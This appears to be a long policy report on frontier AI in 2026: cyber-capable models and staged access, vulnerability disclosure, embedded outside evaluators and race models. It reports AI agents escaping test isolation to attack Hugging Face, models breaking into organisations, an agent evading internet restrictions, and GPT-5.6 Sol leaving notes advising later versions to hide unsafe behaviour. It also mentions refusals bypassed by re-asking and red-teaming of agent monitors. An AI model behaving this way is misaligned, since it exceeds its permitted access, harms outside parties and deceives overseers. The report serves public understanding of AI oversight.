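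Anthropic said in May that many fixes were still to come, because software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 960 of those early reports would still have had no known fix after five months. Some of those reports were probably duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

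Anthropic is also short of people to check what its models find. It pays six outside firms to reproduce the flaws and judge how serious they are. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94%, but fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had reached a maintainer. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without this check, sometimes because maintainers asked for them unfiltered. Other maintainers asked the company to slow down so they had time to design repairs.

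In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. By then, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the average presumably covers just those 75. The average for all 530 will be longer, because the flaws that take the least time to fix are finished first.

In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's detailed records with the headline numbers on its dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the records listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Another 18 flaws had been repaired before Anthropic reported them. Of the five findings sent to the maintainer of curl, a widely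 used tool for transferring data, only one was a vulnerability. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat Garrity's comparison.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the share of findings confirmed as real includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix, so a finding can be real but give the maintainer nothing useful to do.

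The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic can't safely publish an unfixed flaw, so it posts a kind of digital fingerprint of each one. When it later releases the details, outsiders can check whether they match the fingerprint. A match shows that the company hasn't changed its account, but not that the flaw was serious.

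Money may widen the gap between companies and volunteers. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further in simulated attacks when it was allowed more computing. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Most volunteers have no budget for that. Glasswing's free credits can help them look for flaws, but volunteers are also short of time to check reports and write repairs. Anthropic's $4 million in donations is closer to what they need, but it equals only 4% of the credits' maximum value.

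### More fixes, but few flaws that attackers use

Most software flaws never hurt anyone. Krebs on Security reports that security organisations had listed about 95,000 new vulnerabilities by early November 2026, while the American government had added only 217 to its list of those known to have been exploited. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable says AI is finding more flaws, but not more of the ones that matter (CyberScoop, 2026).

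He may be right that most of the new fixes matter little to any one organisation. But the number of exploited flaws could also be low because defenders fixed some dangerous ones in time, and nobody can count the attacks this prevented. The government's list also misses attacks that no one has noticed. The totals for fixes show that software makers are working harder, but they don't measure how much safer users are.

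The volume of updates creates work for every organisation that runs the software, which has to decide which ones are urgent, test them and install them. Disclosure has also become less complete. By its June release, Microsoft had provided fixes for 360 browser flaws that month, about ten times the usual number, and it stopped listing flaws from Chromium, the code its browser shares with Google's, in its security guide (Krebs on Security's *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026)).

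### Guidance, rules and insurance

Governments responded quickly with advice. In April two British ministers warned businesses in an open letter that AI was increasing the risk of attack, according to an article reposted on longform.social. AISI told organisations to install updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. Security experts recommended these steps long before Mythos Preview, and both AISI and Anthropic say they have become more urgent.

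There is less sign of change in binding rules. Microsoft said in May that it would keep its monthly update schedule and its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix, but told customers to expect more emergency updates in between. Duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began to apply on 11 September, as The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* notes. Legislators passed the law in 2024, so it can't be a response to Mythos Preview.

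On 27 August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a letter about the danger of AI attacks. Weeks earlier, AI models had escaped from tests and broken into several organisations, including Hugging Face. The signatories ask AI companies to give their best models to defenders such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, and governments to help pay for cyberdefence (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026). Insurers also signed the letter (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode*, 2026). They could press customers to update their software sooner by charging more to those that are slow, but signing the letter doesn't show that any of them has done so.

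### A shared standard or a scarce product

Staged access means giving defenders a powerful model first, and other people later or never. Paulo Carvão described Anthropic's decision as a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models (*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, 2026). The developer Simon Willison, who is not involved in the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary because the industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026).

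OpenAI has since done something similar. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability Critical. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full functions. OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders through its Daybreak programme.

Two competing companies now restrict the same ability in much the same way, which looks like the start of a shared safety standard. Competition may not be the reason, because OpenAI's own framework already called for safeguards at the Critical level. Anthropic probably made OpenAI's decision easier by showing that a company could withhold part of a model and still find customers for it.

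Anthropic also sells access to the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced on launch day that approved customers could use it through Amazon's cloud. Once participants have used their free credits, Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it writes. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell freely also gets a lot of publicity. Some critics have raised antitrust objections to letting a few large companies have it first.

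Anthropic's decisions about access fit a real attempt to help defenders, and they are also good business. The programme began with some of the world's richest companies, but their software runs on billions of devices, so a safety plan would have started with many of the same names. If Anthropic mainly wanted to sell a scarce product, we would expect it to favour the customers who pay most and to keep the group small. Instead, it widened the programme, and it lets open-source maintainers apply. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify, covering newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1. The two motives will conflict when a defender can't pay, or when an independent researcher wants access to check the company's claims.

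Staged access is still a voluntary standard. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide who qualifies, and neither can stop another developer from releasing an equally capable model to everyone.

### Four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models at hacking.

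AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks and matched each open model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. In the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI trusts this comparison less because it has only a few such simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models seem to be catching up.

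They are also cheap and easy to misuse. A full attempt at the network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

A gap of four to seven months after Mythos Preview would put an open model of similar ability between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against using its result this way, because it can't predict whether open models will repeat a jump as large as the one in April. A later test supports that caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. They also found that Kimi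 K3's safeguards didn't block attacks.

Even seven months is a tight schedule for defenders. A software maker may use the full 90 days to fix a reported flaw. The financial research company Moody's found that organisations typically need three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*. Together, these steps take about six months, not counting the time needed to find and check the flaw. A defender who gets the closed model on its first day could just finish within a seven-month gap, but not a four-month one. An organisation that has to wait for general release starts later.

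Attackers can also study an update to learn what it fixes, and Microsoft warns that AI makes this faster. The months between publishing a fix and installing it everywhere may therefore become more dangerous, even as software makers improve. This is why Anthropic and AISI both stress measures that don't depend on any single update arriving in time, such as a second proof of identity at login and watching for intruders.

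## The 2026 pledge to let outside evaluators into AI companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Within hours, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders can therefore compare what the two companies promised on the same safety standard with what each delivered. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six people from METR roughly the access Amodei had described. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, on terms that fall well short of what Altman had promised.

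### The attack on Hugging Face

The promises followed several accidents that summer. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's August report on the attack found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

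OpenAI then paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company announced that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In February, however, it had dropped its general promise to pause.

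OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

These pauses slowed the companies down, so they are better evidence of a change in safety practice than a published promise. But the companies were mostly reacting to what their own models had done or might do. Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after OpenAI's and may have been partly influenced by it, but Anthropic's own break-ins would explain the announcement just as well.

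The investigation of the attack also showed how little outside evaluators can learn in a short visit. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details (Mother Jones).

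The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, but it can't do them unless a company grants it access, so it depends on the companies it evaluates much as New York's garages depended on their customers.

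### What each company promised

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: embedded evaluators, agreement among companies on standards and pace, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first. He wrote that evaluators would get a desk, a badge, a company laptop and access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and that they could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) notes that his model was banking supervision, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

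The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Only OpenAI matched the specific commitment. Altman called "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". The others promised less:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction and that the details needed work. He didn't offer to let evaluators in, and referred instead to his own proposal for an outside standards body.
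- Elon Musk, whose company xAI now operates as SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" without saying about what.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and mechanisms to make the proposals "more than just talk", but wanted both open and closed models to thrive and no handful of companies in control.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model.

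Outside assessment wasn't new to most of these companies. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all taken part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside their developers, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had also described a programme of testing by outside experts. Amodei and Altman were offering broader access that depended less on the company's permission at each step.

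### The evaluators' conditions

Researchers quickly tried to define what a credible arrangement would need. On 18 September more than 100 of them signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), and by October there were more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
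2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence. The company may redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. Companies must not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
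5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff.

The letter's signatories also want evaluators to be able to report directly to a company's board. If a finding were too sensitive to publish, someone with authority over the chief executive would still learn about it.

Some signatories lead organisations that sell or provide evaluations, so they stood to gain if this work became more common and better protected. But the conditions mostly restrict the evaluators' freedom to do other business as well as the company's freedom to interfere. The chief executive of Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI models, signed in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted narrower terms from OpenAI, perhaps because it thought that some access was better than none, or that it had little power to insist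 on more.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic at first sought terms that fell short of Amodei's promise. As late as 5 October, both it and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

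One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had become more open. Anthropic said that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge a redaction in public without revealing what it covers. Customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models stay off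 limits.

Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This is the company's own description of the terms, so it doesn't show how freely employees talk to the evaluators in practice. But the stated terms are close to what Amodei promised, and Anthropic agreed to them within five weeks.

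METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review, but for now SecureBio's arrangement doesn't meet the letter's condition on editorial control.

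Anthropic had also announced a partnership with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Under the letter's first condition, readers would need to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

### A finding without its evidence

A METR report of 5 November shows what deeper access can reveal and how much a company can still hide. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that this project began before the September pledge and is separate from the embedded team, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

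METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it also included unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that progress had hardly changed since Claude Mythos Preview.

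METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, since people can finish individual tasks much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

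Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot". He said that describing what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The second reason is a difficulty for any evaluator, because a description of a faster way to train models is evidence of a risk to the public, but rivals could also use it as instructions. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redaction protects its lead.

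The report probably affected what people outside the company believed. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the findings, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic declared the same thing five days later. It had already told investors that it was close to the threshold, so METR's report may have brought the declaration forward without being the reason for it.

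The estimate is also in tension with Amodei's call for a slowdown, although most of the period METR studied came before his September essay. He had also said that a real slowdown needed other companies and governments to take part. But Anthropic has delivered much of the access it promised while its models kept improving at an unusually high rate, so the promise shouldn't be mistaken for a slowdown.

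### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on Monday 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe what the four organisations will do.

Apollo Research has the most detailed plan. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. They will check whether training rewards this behaviour, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it.

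For this, Apollo gets access to material that testers of a finished product wouldn't have, including relevant code, data, partly trained versions of models and records of what training rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions of itself, advising them to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who saw only the released model might have missed those notes.

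METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within it. It has also agreed in principle to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. According to METR's October account, a METR employee and a Redwood employee had already spent three weeks attacking those systems and found several new weaknesses.

Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some sign of independence, but Goodfire's main audience is still the company it evaluates, so its role differs from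 an inspector's.

OpenAI's restrictions are clearest in Apollo's agreement. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks staff help evaluators notice what they have missed.

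Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers skipped a test to meet a launch date. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo has no other evidence, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't tell them what the engineer said. Engineers may also decide not to talk to Apollo if they need approval first.

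The table compares the letter with these terms and with METR's at Anthropic.

| | Evaluators' letter | OpenAI | Anthropic with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one-on-one | Apollo: approved employees, with others on request | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Internal systems and messages | Same as senior staff who assess the same risks | Selected records and models; no Slack, according to Von Arx | Roughly the same as internal risk teams |
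| Choice of evaluators | Independent organisations, several at each company | OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves individual team members | Anthropic chose METR |
| Redaction | For a limited time and for specific reasons | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge publicly |
| Publication | Evaluators have full editorial control | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, with limits on what staff tell it | No veto over METR's findings |

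OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. This is a meaningful protection if OpenAI keeps to it, but Apollo would have trouble proving a breach, because an embarrassing document often contains genuine trade secrets that OpenAI could cite as its reason for withholding it.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine's judgements warrant some caution, but the restrictions it describes largely match Apollo's statements.

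### "No standard" as a defence

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to work more closely with the evaluators over time, and says it will share what it learns so that the industry can agree on good practice. The evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company to confirm things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators would get "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

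The industry's lack of an agreed standard may explain why agreements differ in their details, but not why OpenAI couldn't offer one trusted evaluator access to internal messages. OpenAI had the evaluators' letter for two months before its announcement, and Anthropic's agreement with METR for one month. The letter also cites AEF-1, an existing set of terms for outside evaluations that a few organisations had begun to use.

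OpenAI has better reasons for caution. Its staff's messages contain customer data and company secrets unrelated to safety. METR also works inside Anthropic, so a careless remark could give information to OpenAI's closest competitor. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they took nothing sensitive. Altman's promise is still hard to reconcile with the agreements, because he knew in September that his company had secrets.

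Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two others who worked on safety, so he may not be neutral, but few people know more about how the company deals with evaluators. Mowshowitz likes the choice of partners and their planned work, but he also thinks the agreements don't meet the pledge. The pilot could still lead to fuller access, as OpenAI says. A sensible test is whether the next agreements let evaluators choose whom to interview and publish what they are told.

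Accounts of these agreements mention no comparable teams at Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft or Meta. METR's work at Anthropic is at an early stage. In October and November METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but when describing them, it didn't say that the embedded team was involved. So by the end of November, there were agreements about access but few published findings that depended on them.

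### Why the companies agreed

The wording and timing of Altman's promise make it very likely that Amodei's prompted it. This is some of the clearest evidence in AI that one company's safety commitment can lead another to make one. It's less useful for explaining why both companies were ready to make such a promise.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research might become too fast for people to control the resulting systems. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic. They said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of progress, but did not ask for embedded evaluators. The statement helps explain why OpenAI was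 already discussing slowing down, but not why Altman chose this safeguard.

The attack on Hugging Face is a more direct cause. It drew public attention to the danger, and the limited investigation that followed showed why outsiders needed better access. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to speak up, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, the analyst Carolina Milanesi said that investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety. Investors may have given Anthropic a reason to strengthen its standards, at least where they could see the result.

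On 29 September President Trump signed the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't specify how evaluators should work. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. According to Mowshowitz, the company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

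That choice may matter, because the Accord is much easier to satisfy. A company could invite an evaluator for a week, approve everything they write and still say it had arranged an independent assessment. But the Accord doesn't fully explain OpenAI's agreements either. Google, Meta and xAI also signed it, and apparently hadn't announced similar teams by then. OpenAI differs from those companies in several ways, including Altman's promise and the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences led to its agreements.

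California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company puts growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability. No court has established either claim. The filing can't have started OpenAI's negotiations with the four organisations, since the company could hardly have completed them in a few days, but the threat of legal action may have given it another reason to finish them.

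Competition also worked against the pledge. Anthropic's example put pressure on OpenAI to promise access, but fear of rivals made both companies want to restrict what evaluators could see, whom they could work for and what they could publish. A company with no close competitors would have less reason to redact the methods behind its progress, though it would also have felt less pressure to promise access.

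### Joint standards and antitrust law

In July, Hassabis proposed a different solution: the United States should create a standards body for frontier AI, paid for by companies and overseen by the federal government. He based the idea on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Developers would give the body their models up to 30 days before release. It would test whether the models can hack or help with biological weapons, and whether they deceive people or try to get around safeguards. It would update these tests every quarter.

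The reviews would be voluntary at first. If the system worked, a model might have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* explains that the body would eventually write tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough.

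This body could reach companies that would never invite an evaluator in. It could also apply the same test to every company, whereas METR, Apollo and SecureBio each work under separately negotiated terms. But a review shortly before release can miss what happens during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its notes during training. The body would need embedded evaluators, or similar access, to look for problems like these while a company is still building a model.

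A joint slowdown raises a problem under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or limit what customers can buy. If several AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, customers wait longer for better products, even when the aim is safety. Amodei has therefore asked the government for permission to coordinate. Altman wrote on 13 September that companies didn't need to wait "for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin.

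The two positions are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI can invite evaluators without asking Google, and it can publish its testing methods for anyone to use. Neither step requires an agreement with competitors about what to sell or when. A shared limit on training or launches would require such an agreement, so Amodei's concern applies more strongly there.

Critics have raised antitrust objections to Project Glasswing too, because a smaller competitor of Microsoft or Apple without early access could be left with less secure software for months. But Anthropic chose the partners, which is different from competitors agreeing to keep others out. The partners can also pass on details of flaws in shared software without discussing prices or launch dates. The objection would be stronger if existing partners could decide who else could join.

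One possible solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from legal action. It might let companies share test methods, accident reports and evidence of new dangers, without protecting discussions of prices or customers. This is fairly easy to justify when everyone can use the information. A safe harbour for pauses would have to go further, because an agreement to delay training necessarily affects what competitors can sell. Government supervision, a fixed end date and publication of the terms would make it harder for companies to use such an agreement to protect their profits.

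Without a way to check compliance, even a legal agreement might not slow anyone down. Embedded evaluators could confirm that each company had kept to its limit, and a commitment that rivals believe can give them a reason to slow down too. But the evaluators' reports would need to include enough evidence for competitors to trust the result, and Anthropic's redactions to the November report show how difficult that could be.

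### The charge of protecting incumbents

Large companies can also benefit from rules that burden smaller ones. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives. Nadella supported outside audits but warned against letting a few organisations control AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump both opposed a slowdown (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Nvidia has an interest in the question because it sells the chips companies use to train their models.

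The simplest way safety rules can favour incumbents is by imposing fixed costs. In a hypothetical example, a full evaluation that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million. Hassabis would exempt models from start-ups and universities that aren't at the frontier, and the board of his proposed standards body would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* adds that the same rules would apply to open and closed frontier models from any country.

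These exemptions only partly answer the charge. The companies that pay for the body would have a strong interest in which models it counts as frontier. A start-up might have to meet the full requirements just as its model becomes good enough to take customers from them. Giving independent members a majority on the board and having the government pay part of the cost for smaller developers would reduce this danger.

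The September pledge is less vulnerable to the charge because it binds only the companies that make it. They bear the cost and risk revealing secrets, while a start-up can carry on as before. The charge would become more serious if a law required every developer to have embedded evaluators and there weren't enough qualified people. METR raised commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so it can hire, but experienced evaluators take time to train. If companies also stopped evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at once, a new developer might find that the best ones were already working at its largest competitors.

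## What models and an experiment say about speed and safety in a race

AI companies have often given competition as their reason for moving faster or promising less. Economists and other researchers have built simple mathematical models to work out when such pressure should make a technology less safe. In these models, a race becomes dangerous when finishing first brings a large reward and precautions take time. The models differ on whether more competitors make the race more dangerous, and in one of them competition can also make companies wait.

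Each model is solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone may still be worse off than if they had all chosen differently, which is how careful people can end up in a race to the bottom. A model's results follow from its assumptions, so how much we can learn from it about AI depends on how well those assumptions fit the industry.

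### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that a journal published in 2016, study teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They use these symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
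- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much teams dislike losing to each other.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Teams don't care who wins when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

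Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the other team could then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Even if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing a level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the second team cuts its precautions and wins.

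If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team has to go below 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth slightly less than 0.2 to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by overtaking. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is therefore the lead divided by the enmity, 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. At that level, the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe. If enmity rose to 1 and the lead stayed at 0.2, that maximum would fall to 0.2.

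This gives some support to Amodei's view that a careful company can do more good by staying ahead. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it would lose everything in a disaster. A real company might use some of its lead to develop new products instead, especially if the harm would fall mostly on other people. The model also predicts that companies cut precautions when a race is close, as Google did before it launched Bard.

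### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the average gap between the best two is *μ* / (*n* + 1), so with more teams, the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

Armstrong and colleagues examine the less obvious effect of information by comparing teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 0.5. When *μ* is small, teams differ little in capability, and one can easily win by cutting precautions. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the winner.

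| What each team knows | *μ* | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 78% | 86% |
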